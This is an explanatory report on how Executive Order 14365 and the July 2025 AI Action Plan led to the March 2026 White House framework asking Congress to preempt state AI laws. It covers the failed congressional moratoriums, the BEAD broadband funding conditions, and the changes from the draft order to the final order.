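# How Executive Order 14365 led to the March 2026 White House AI framework

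## What are the executive order and the framework?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed four federal agencies to act against state artificial intelligence (AI) laws, and told two White House officials to draft a proposal to Congress for a single national policy that would override conflicting state laws. The White House published that proposal on 20 March 2026 as "A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations". Because the two titles are similar, this report calls the December directive "the order" and the March proposal "the framework".

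The states, rather than Congress, have done most of the legislating on AI in the United States. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, counted more than 149 key state laws on AI and its risks since 2019, in at least 40 states, led by governors of both parties. The administration wanted one national standard instead. Congress turned down the idea twice in 2025, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), and the White House then issued the order.

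### The two documents

The order is short. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, puts it at just under 1,400 words in nine sections. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes up three pages of the Federal Register, the journal in which the government prints presidential documents. Sections 1 and 2 state the order's purpose and policy, sections 3 to 8 contain its instructions, and section 9 contains routine legal provisions.

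The order's one-sentence policy commits the United States to global AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Officials must judge state laws by whether they conflict with this policy, but the order defines neither "minimally burdensome" nor "onerous", its word for the state laws it targets. In practice, an onerous AI law is one that the Commerce Department finds to be in conflict with the policy, which gives the department considerable discretion.

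The framework is about as brief, with a cover and three pages of text in seven parts. It covers subjects from child safety to job training and ends with a request to override state laws. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes it as a non-binding list of recommendations with no directives for the executive branch. In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 22 of the 27 main bullet points open with "Congress should", and none of the text is a draft statute. For any of it to become law, a member of Congress would have to turn it into a bill, both chambers would have to pass the bill, and the president would ordinarily have to sign it. In its press release, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the White House gives this as its aim for "the coming months".

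The order and the framework both grew out of the Action Plan, the AI strategy that the administration published in July 2025. On signing day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the order as delivering on that plan. The National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* traces the framework back to the plan as well.

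### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the departments and agencies the president runs. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the power counts as an inherent part of the presidency, but that the legal effect of any one order varies.

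An executive order has the force of law if it rests on appropriate authority, according to Chu and Garvey's *Executive Orders* (2014). For example, the National Constitution Center cites an immigration statute that lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival the president finds harmful to the country. An order under that statute can bind people outside the government because Congress has already given the president that power.

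The order on AI has no comparable legal basis. Its opening line invokes only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. The other statutes it cites concern the Commerce Secretary's duties, broadband grants and deceptive business practices, and none of them lets a president cancel a state law. Trump could therefore tell the Attorney General to assemble a team of lawyers or the Commerce Department to publish a list, but he could not repeal, suspend or override a Colorado statute by executive order, and the order does not claim to. Bullock makes this point, and the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and Baker Botts (2026) agree that the order itself preempts nothing.

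Politicians of both parties made the same point more forcefully. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", as MultiState (2025) reported. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, went further and called the order unconstitutional because an executive order "cannot create law", in a statement quoted by Government Technology. DeSantis and Lieu are right about the limits of executive orders, but those limits alone don't make this order unconstitutional. Telling agencies to study, sue and make proposals is not an attempt to create law, and whether each later agency action is lawful has to be settled separately.

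The order gives the Justice Department and other agencies no new legal powers, according to the Brennan Center. Government lawyers who ask a judge to strike down a state AI law must still base their case on the Constitution or existing federal law.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. Sehgal (2026), in slides for Vermont legislators, noted that a president can revoke a predecessor's order without anyone else's approval, and that most do. Trump, for example, revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. Congress can pass a statute that contradicts an order, but the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. Courts can review whether an order stays within the president's authority.

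The order can still matter, because an agency can put pressure on a state without overriding any of its laws, for instance by withholding money. Bullock thinks the funding section has the most potential to affect what states do. Early evidence suggests that the order did not deter states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June 2026, reported that lawmakers had introduced more AI bills that year than the year before. At that point, the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld funds under the order.

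### Preemption

Congress can displace state law with federal law, which an executive order cannot do. This is called preemption, and it comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with federal law, the federal law prevails (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019, *Federal Preemption*).

Suppose a state passes a law requiring any company that offers a chatbot to its residents, including companies based elsewhere, to publish a description of the data used to train the chatbot or pay a fine. Congress has passed no law on the subject. If the president then signs an executive order calling such rules burdensome, companies still have to publish the description, and the state can still fine those that don't.

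Congress could then pass a statute, signed by the president, that requires developers to file a description of their training data confidentially with a federal agency and bars states from imposing their own training-data disclosure rules. Once the statute took effect, the state could no longer enforce its rule. The rule might stay in the state code for years, but a company facing a fine under it could go to court and win.

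That statute's ban on state rules is express preemption, meaning Congress spells out what states may not do. Without the ban, the company might still win, but its case would be harder because a judge would have to infer the conflict. Duke University (2022) sets out the main ways a judge can do so. Congress may have regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules. It may be impossible to obey both laws, as it would be if the federal statute made publishing the description a crime. Or a company could obey both, but the state rule would defeat the federal purpose. In the example, publishing the description would make the promise of confidentiality pointless.

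According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), one federal purpose that a state law can frustrate is setting a regulatory ceiling, a level of regulation that states may not exceed. A "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI has to work as a ceiling, because it would do little for companies if states could add to it.

Congress can also keep some state laws in force by including a savings clause, a provision that exempts certain kinds of state law from preemption. The hypothetical statute might exempt disclosure rules for chatbots aimed at children. People in the AI debate usually call such an exemption a carve-out, and much of the bargaining over preemption is about which carve-outs to include.

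Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law too, by issuing regulations. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) notes that Congress must generally have given the agency authority both to regulate and to displace state law, and that a policy statement alone generally preempts nothing. This is a problem for the order's instructions to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

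### Sacks and Kratsios

The order assigns the drafting of the proposal to two White House officials by title, without naming them. In December 2025, David Sacks was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios was the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the first White House "AI and crypto czar" (Washington Examiner, *White House unveils new framework to guide Congress on AI policy*). He held the post as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff. According to a September 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), such employees can work no more than 130 days in any 365, follow looser ethics rules than regular employees, and may receive private pay for time spent on government work. Kratsios had a more conventional job as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology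 Policy and was also assistant to the president.

The order gives Sacks a wider role than Kratsios. Every section from 3 to 8 involves Sacks as Special Advisor, usually by requiring an agency to consult him, while Kratsios's office appears only in sections 3, 4 and 8. Bullock doubted, however, that Sacks, "one man, and a very busy man at that", would have the staff to review every agency's grant programs.

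Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, six days after the framework came out. Reuters reported that he told Bloomberg Television his time as a special government employee had run out. Mitchell (2026) explained in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that the 130 days he was allowed to serve had not been consecutive. Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology.

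### Who had to do what

Section 5 refers to non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program that Congress created in 2021 to help states extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. Non-deployment funds are the BEAD money left over once a state has paid for its approved construction, about $21 billion nationally.

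| Section | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 (30 days) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the onerous ones and those to refer to the task force | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NTIA | Issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
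| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Determine whether they may tie discretionary grants to states' not passing, or not enforcing, conflicting AI laws | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the section 4 evaluation identifies such laws |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Issue a policy statement on when federal law against deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 (90 days) |
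| 8 | Sacks and Kratsios | Prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None |

The Justice Department set up its task force a day early, but other agencies were slower. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reported that the broadband guidance had not appeared on time. The FTC issued its statement nearly four months late, on 1 July 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026), and only as a proposal, which was open for public comment until the end of that month (FTC, 2026). The framework, which had no deadline, came out well before the FTC's statement.

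### Timeline

- **20 January 2025:** Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes almost unanimously against a moratorium, a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the Action Plan.
- **19 November 2025:** A draft of the order leaks.
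- **10 December 2025:** The House passes the annual defense bill without a preemption provision, as The Spokesman-Review reported.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the order.
- **16 December 2025:** The Federal Register prints the order.
- **9 January 2026:** Attorney General Pam Bondi sets up the AI Litigation Task Force.
- **11 March 2026:** The 90-day deadline arrives for the Commerce evaluation, the broadband notice and the FTC statement.
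- **18 March 2026:** Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, releases a discussion draft of a national AI bill.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes the framework.
- **26 March 2026:** Sacks steps down as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

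## What did the July 2025 AI Action Plan say about state AI laws?

The Action Plan covered state AI laws in one short passage. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules before awarding AI-related money, and told the FCC to study whether state rules interfered with its work. It also said the federal government should leave "prudent" state laws alone. The plan did not ask Congress to preempt state laws, though Trump called for a single federal standard in the speech launching it.

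### How the plan came about

Trump called for the plan in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The order gave his assistants for science and technology and for national security, along with his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, 180 days to write a plan for sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Most of the order's other instructions were about undoing Biden's AI policies inside the federal government, and none concerned state AI laws.

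The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public for ideas. The National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on OSTP's behalf on 6 February, with responses due by 15 March. The notice suggested about twenty topics, including computer chips, export controls, and "regulation and governance," but did not mention preemption of state laws. NITRD, the federal computing research program that collected the responses, posted 10,068 of them.

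Every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, so it is hard to show that any particular comment shaped the plan. However, NOTUS reported that Sacks said the administration had designed the plan with private-sector input.

### Who asked for preemption

In proposals submitted on 13 March, OpenAI argued that the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states could slow American progress just as competition from China was growing. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that the company proposed giving AI companies "big and small" some relief from state rules if they voluntarily gave the government access to their models. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's complaint about "overly burdensome state laws".

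According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google asked the White House to back a federal law that would prevent "a patchwork of laws at the state level", above all for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In its own summary, Google called the state rules a "chaotic patchwork" and used the word "preempt".

Other companies wanted something similar. *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation to Stop Patchwork* (2025), a review by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, found that most comments from the country's most influential technology companies favored a unified federal approach. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* also listed regulatory consistency among the common themes, but noted that the companies differed on how to achieve it. Not all of these comments amount to requests for preemption, because a company can want a national standard without wanting Congress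 to bar states from adding to it. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reported disagreement over how far federal legislation should go.

In March 2025, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group, said of OpenAI's preemption proposal that "it confuses me a little bit". The Verge Today (2025), which reported the remark, noted that OpenAI had not proposed a national framework to replace the state laws. Ball then joined OSTP and became the plan's primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. His remark was about one company's proposal, so it doesn't explain why the plan left preemption out.

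Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, signed the finished plan. They held the three offices that Trump had named in January. The December order left the national security adviser out of drafting the legislative recommendation.

### The passage on state regulation

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) discusses state laws at the start of its part on innovation, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". It says AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at either the state or the federal level. It therefore recommends that the federal government keep AI-related funding away from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but also respect "states' rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

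The plan then recommends five actions. Two deal only with federal regulations. OSTP would ask businesses and the public which ones hinder AI, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The other three deal with funding, the FCC and the FTC.

The AI Action Plan also instructed OMB to work with agencies that run "AI-related discretionary funding programs", in which the agency has some choice over who gets the money. As far as existing law allowed, those agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when making awards and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award".

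Suppose an agency offers grants to help hospitals adopt AI that reads X-rays, and one state requires a two-year approval process before any hospital can use such a tool. The agency could reasonably decide that its money would achieve less there. A law in the same state about AI-generated campaign ads would not justify cutting the grant, because it would not affect how hospitals use the tool.

Read this way, the instruction is fairly narrow. But "regulatory climate" is vague and "may hinder" is an easy standard to meet, so an agency that wanted to punish a state could probably have used the instruction to justify it. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, quoted by CFO Dive, thought the plan gave agencies a "broad mandate" and noted that it did not explain how to tell a burdensome law from a prudent one or specify which funds agencies could withhold. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports,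 similarly complained in a statement reported by TechTarget that states could not tell what money they stood to lose.

The plan told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the commission its authority over telephone, radio and other communications. It did not tell the FCC to override state laws, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, it implicitly suggested that the commission might later issue preemptive rules or go to court. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) expected legal challenges to both the funding and the FCC measures, depending on how agencies asserted preemption and which funds they tried to withhold.

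The FTC instruction, though listed with the others, aimed to ease federal enforcement against companies and did not address state laws. It called for a review of investigations the commission had opened under Biden, to make sure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the commission's final orders, consent decrees (settlements with the force of a court order) and injunctions, so that any with the same effect could be changed or set aside.

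The plan came out weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) reported that opponents considered the funding instruction the same moratorium under a different name. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, said more cautiously that the plan included "elements" of the moratorium.

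EPIC's wording is more accurate. As CSET notes, the failed proposals in Congress had included tying certain federal funds to states' not enforcing their AI laws, and the plan also used funding as pressure. But a moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws, while under the plan a state could enforce all of them and risk losing only some of its grants. The Alliance for the Future, an industry group, read the instruction more favorably. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of favorable reactions, it predicted that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be better placed to get federal support.

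The caveat about prudent laws gave states little to rely on. It appears in the statement of principle, but none of the five recommended actions implements it. No agency was responsible for deciding which laws were prudent, and a state that lost a grant had no definition to cite.

### Trump's call for a single federal standard

Trump launched the plan on 23 July 2025 at an AI summit in Washington hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology group, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025) has the transcript. "We also have to have a single federal standard," Trump told the audience, "not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future." He added that someone had warned him before he went on stage that saying this would be unpopular.

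Trump argued that if companies had to operate under 50 sets of laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". He said one "crazy governor" who disliked the industry could put a company out of business. He wanted one standard that "supersedes all states", so that companies would not end up "in litigation with 43 states at one time".

The argument is strongest for rules about how a company builds a model, since a company usually trains a model once and offers it nationwide. If one large state required changes to training, customers everywhere might get the changed model. The argument is weaker for rules about how AI is used, because a hospital in Ohio doesn't have to follow a California rule for California hospitals. Trump did not draw this distinction in the speech. The White House made the same argument in its December summary of the order, objecting to letting "the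 most restrictive States" dictate national policy.

Trump did not mention Congress when he argued for a single standard, saying only that "you have to have a federal rule and regulation". Replacing all state AI laws with one standard would in practice need a statute, but the plan did not propose one. The White House described the plan's contents as recommendations "that this Administration can deliver", and the passage on regulation assigns all its actions to executive offices and federal agencies. CSET also notes that the plan, unlike the framework, focuses heavily on executive branch agencies.

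### What agencies did between July and December 2025

On launch day, Kratsios promised more than 90 policy actions over the coming year but said some details were still in development (Michigan Public, 2025). The plan did not bind agencies, unlike three executive orders issued the same day (IAPP, *AI in every home*). One order sped up federal permits for data centers, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", was meant to keep the government's own AI systems free of ideological bias (Akin Gump, *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, 2025). By December, Trump was making a related complaint that state laws forced companies to build bias into their models.

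According to Fox News (2025), the administration also said before the speech that federal agencies would now review their rules and repeal those that hindered AI, and that it was asking companies to name the barriers they faced.

There is less evidence that agencies acted on the July instruction about state funding. In the opening section of the December order, Trump credited the administration with updating federal rules and encouraging the use of AI, but did not claim that any agency had limited a state's funding. Section 5(b) of the order also required a grant review, much of which agencies would already have had to do to carry out the July instruction. This suggests that agencies were not yet applying the instruction across the government.

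### From the plan to the order

The table compares the plan's instructions with those in the order, as printed in the Federal Register.

| Subject | Action Plan, July 2025 | Order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband money | No mention of BEAD in the passage on state laws | States with onerous AI laws are ineligible for non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows |
| Other grants | Agencies with AI-related discretionary programs consider a state's AI rules, and limit funding if the rules may make it less effective | All agencies determine whether they may require states not to pass conflicting AI laws, or not to enforce them |
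| FCC | Evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that preempts state laws |
| FTC | Review its own past cases against companies | Explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs |
| State laws to leave alone | "Prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation | The legislative recommendation may not propose preempting certain kinds of law, including child safety laws |
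| Lawsuits against states | None | A Justice Department task force |
| List of state laws | None | The Commerce evaluation |
| Request to Congress | None | A recommendation for a uniform federal policy |

The order's biggest change to the plan was in funding. Under the plan, an agency would weigh a state's AI laws and count them against the state only if they might make a particular award less effective. Under the order, a state with an onerous AI law is ineligible for its non-deployment funds. Commerce only has to find that the law conflicts with the national policy of minimal burdens, not that it would slow the state's broadband construction or waste the money.

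Trump did try to connect state AI laws to broadband funding. His order requires the broadband notice to describe how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD-funded construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. But this claim is about the combined effect of many states' laws. It doesn't show that any one state's law would make that state's broadband grant less effective, which the plan's test would have required.

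Trump's December order also changed who judges state laws. Under the July plan, each agency was to judge them in light of its own programs, so a state might have lost one grant and kept another. The order made a single Commerce Department evaluation decisive for the non-deployment funds.

For other grants, the order is stricter than the July plan in some ways and weaker in one. It covers all discretionary programs, not just those related to AI, and the condition it describes is much tougher. A state that already has a conflicting law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it for as long as the grant runs. But the order only requires agencies to determine whether they may impose such a condition, while the plan told OMB to ensure that they limited funding.

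The order is more specific than the plan's word "prudent". It lists child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI as areas that the legislative recommendation must leave to the states, with some qualifications. However, the list restricts only what Sacks and Kratsios could propose to Congress. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce evaluation and funding contain no such exemptions, so a state could in principle lose broadband money over a child safety law that the order protects from the proposed federal statute.

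## Why did the White House turn to an executive order?

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress twice declined in 2025 to override state AI laws. The first attempt was a moratorium in the Republican budget bill, and the second was a provision meant for the annual defense bill. An order could not suspend state laws, but Trump could sign one without a vote in Congress. The order also revived an idea from the Senate's version of the moratorium by seeking to make states choose between their AI laws and federal broadband money.

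### The House moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). Most of the bill concerned Trump's domestic priorities, such as taxes and immigration, but one provision would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The law firm DLA Piper noted that the ban had limited exceptions. Late changes to the text exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to the IAPP.

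The moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. Supporters said it would stop a confusing patchwork of state laws and give Congress time to write its own.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no if she had known about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition alone could have defeated it.

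### How broadband money became involved

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget from such bills, so a ban on enforcing state AI laws was clearly at risk of being removed.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal spending. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The new text, which the committee released on 5 June, added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure. To receive any of it, a state would have to pause its AI regulations.

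Under the text, NTIA could also "deobligate", or take back, BEAD funds it had already awarded to a state if that state did not comply with the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) explained. The link between state AI laws and broadband money began six months before the order, as a way around a Senate rule.

Cruz revised the text on 25 June. In the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, Republicans described the ten-year pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". Cruz's office said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, said it still held $42 billion in BEAD funding "hostage" (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*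 (2025)).

Neither description was quite right. If a state with a $1 billion BEAD grant had accepted $10 million of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the Commerce Department could have taken back the $1 billion as well. On Cruz's reading, a state that refused the $10 million would have kept its original grant. But Cantwell's office argued that the Commerce Secretary could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans without it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, also thought the wording could easily be read to cover all BEAD funds.

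The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, twice found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, but Cruz still had to find enough votes.

### The Blackburn compromise and the 99–1 vote

The moratorium had wide business support. Cruz's staff collected endorsements from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and others in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Many of the endorsers argued that different rules in every state would hurt small companies most. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, and that Sacks and Kratsios both backed it.

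The broader opposition to the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell. The attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee joined Cantwell and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to discuss how the moratorium would leave consumers exposed to harm from AI. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators also objected that it put popular internet grants at risk.

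Blackburn had a Tennessee law to defend. The state, home to a large music industry, gives people a property right in their own voice, including when someone imitates it with AI. At the end of June, she agreed with Cruz on a weaker version of the moratorium, which would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said the change would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

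However, states could enforce the exempted laws only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company sued under Tennessee's voice law could have argued, for example, that checking all of its model's songs for imitated voices was such a burden. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the compromise "a wolf in sheep's clothing" in a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

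Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the night of 30 June. She said the wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own child safety and privacy laws before blocking state ones.

Populist conservatives had been pressing Blackburn to back out. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts a political podcast, and his allies offered to support her if she did, according to a Verge story reproduced by TechYes. They also phoned Trump's team to ask that he stay silent on the issue. Bannon complained that Cruz would have made Republican states choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting them internet access.

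Blackburn then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025).

The 99 votes exaggerate how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. After the deal collapsed, he had suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Inside Privacy reported that Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised afterward to keep working toward "state preemption in the end".

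### The defense bill

Three weeks later, the White House told agencies in its Action Plan to consider states' AI rules when awarding some grants. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, made the next serious attempt in Congress by trying to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so party leaders often try to attach proposals that might not pass alone.

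This time, Trump backed the effort in public. On 18 November he posted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Axios, *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*, 2025) and urged Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately. Sacks led the late push for the provision, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

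Scalise and his allies did not publish a text, and it is unclear what they would have put to a vote. Unlike the summer moratorium, some proposals circulating in Congress would have replaced state measures with a narrow set of federal standards. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in".

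Lawmakers on the defense committees in both chambers resisted. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing the idea, and faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions also sent letters, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the provision. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said it was "mostly red states" that were acting to protect children and asked why Congress would "cut their legs out from under them", The Washington Stand reported.

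On 2 December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", though he was still looking for another bill to carry preemption, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported. The compromise defense bill came out on 7 December without it.

### The leaked draft

The White House had already prepared an alternative. On 19 November, the day after Trump's post, a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked. The news site Transformer published the full text. The draft called for a Justice Department task force to sue states, a Commerce Department review of their AI laws, and restrictions on BEAD money. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that Sacks had a part in most of the agency work, and said that an order would have much less force than legislation.

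Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, described the BEAD provision as borrowed from the summer's moratorium. The mechanism is similar, but Cruz wanted Congress to write the condition into law and offered states new money for accepting it. The draft offered no new money and left the Commerce Department to impose the condition on funds from an existing program. It also covered much more money, about $21 billion in non-deployment funds, whereas Cruz maintained that his condition covered only $500 million.

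The Byrd rule doesn't apply to executive orders, so the White House used broadband money for a different reason, to make it expensive for states to keep their AI laws.

There is good evidence that the order was a fallback. Punchbowl News reported in November that it was the White House's backup plan if Congress failed to pass a moratorium, according to another Verge story reproduced by TechYes. On 21 November, while the defense bill was still being negotiated, the White House put the draft order on hold (Reuters, *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws*, 2025). On 8 December, the day after the defense bill came out without preemption, Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order. The order's final text also says the administration must act "until such a national standard exists".

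But the White House may not always have meant to wait for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025) cited a Politico report that the White House planned to issue the order as early as 21 November. Trump still sought legislation when he signed the order, which, like the draft, called for a proposal to Congress.

### What changed between the draft and the final order

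The final order kept the draft's main instructions to agencies. The changes below mostly concern its tone and what the White House would ask Congress to do.

| Subject | Draft, 19 November | Final order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
| State laws singled out | A California disclosure law and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination | The Colorado law only |
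| Authors of the legislative recommendation | Sacks and the White House director of legislative affairs | Sacks and Kratsios |
| Carve-outs in the recommendation | None | Child safety, data center infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI, and other topics to be decided |
| Goals for the national framework | A minimally burdensome national standard | The same, but also protecting children and communities, preventing censorship and respecting copyrights |
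| Laws that make a state ineligible for non-deployment funds | Those the Commerce evaluation identifies | Those the evaluation identifies as onerous |
| Favorable findings about state laws | No mention | The evaluation may identify laws that promote innovation |

The California law, SB 53, requires AI developers to disclose and report information about their models. The draft order had dismissed the law as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The final order omits that passage, along with a claim that "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" were behind such laws. Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to benefit themselves.

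The order could still affect California's law, SB 53, after the state's name was removed. The Commerce Department still had to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information, and it could still find SB 53 onerous. The White House also repeated some of the deleted material in its signing-day fact sheet, where it named California alongside Colorado and complained of more than 1,000 state AI bills.

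The change put Kratsios, instead of the official who handles the president's relations with Congress, in charge of the recommendation with Sacks. Kratsios and Sacks had both supported the summer moratorium.

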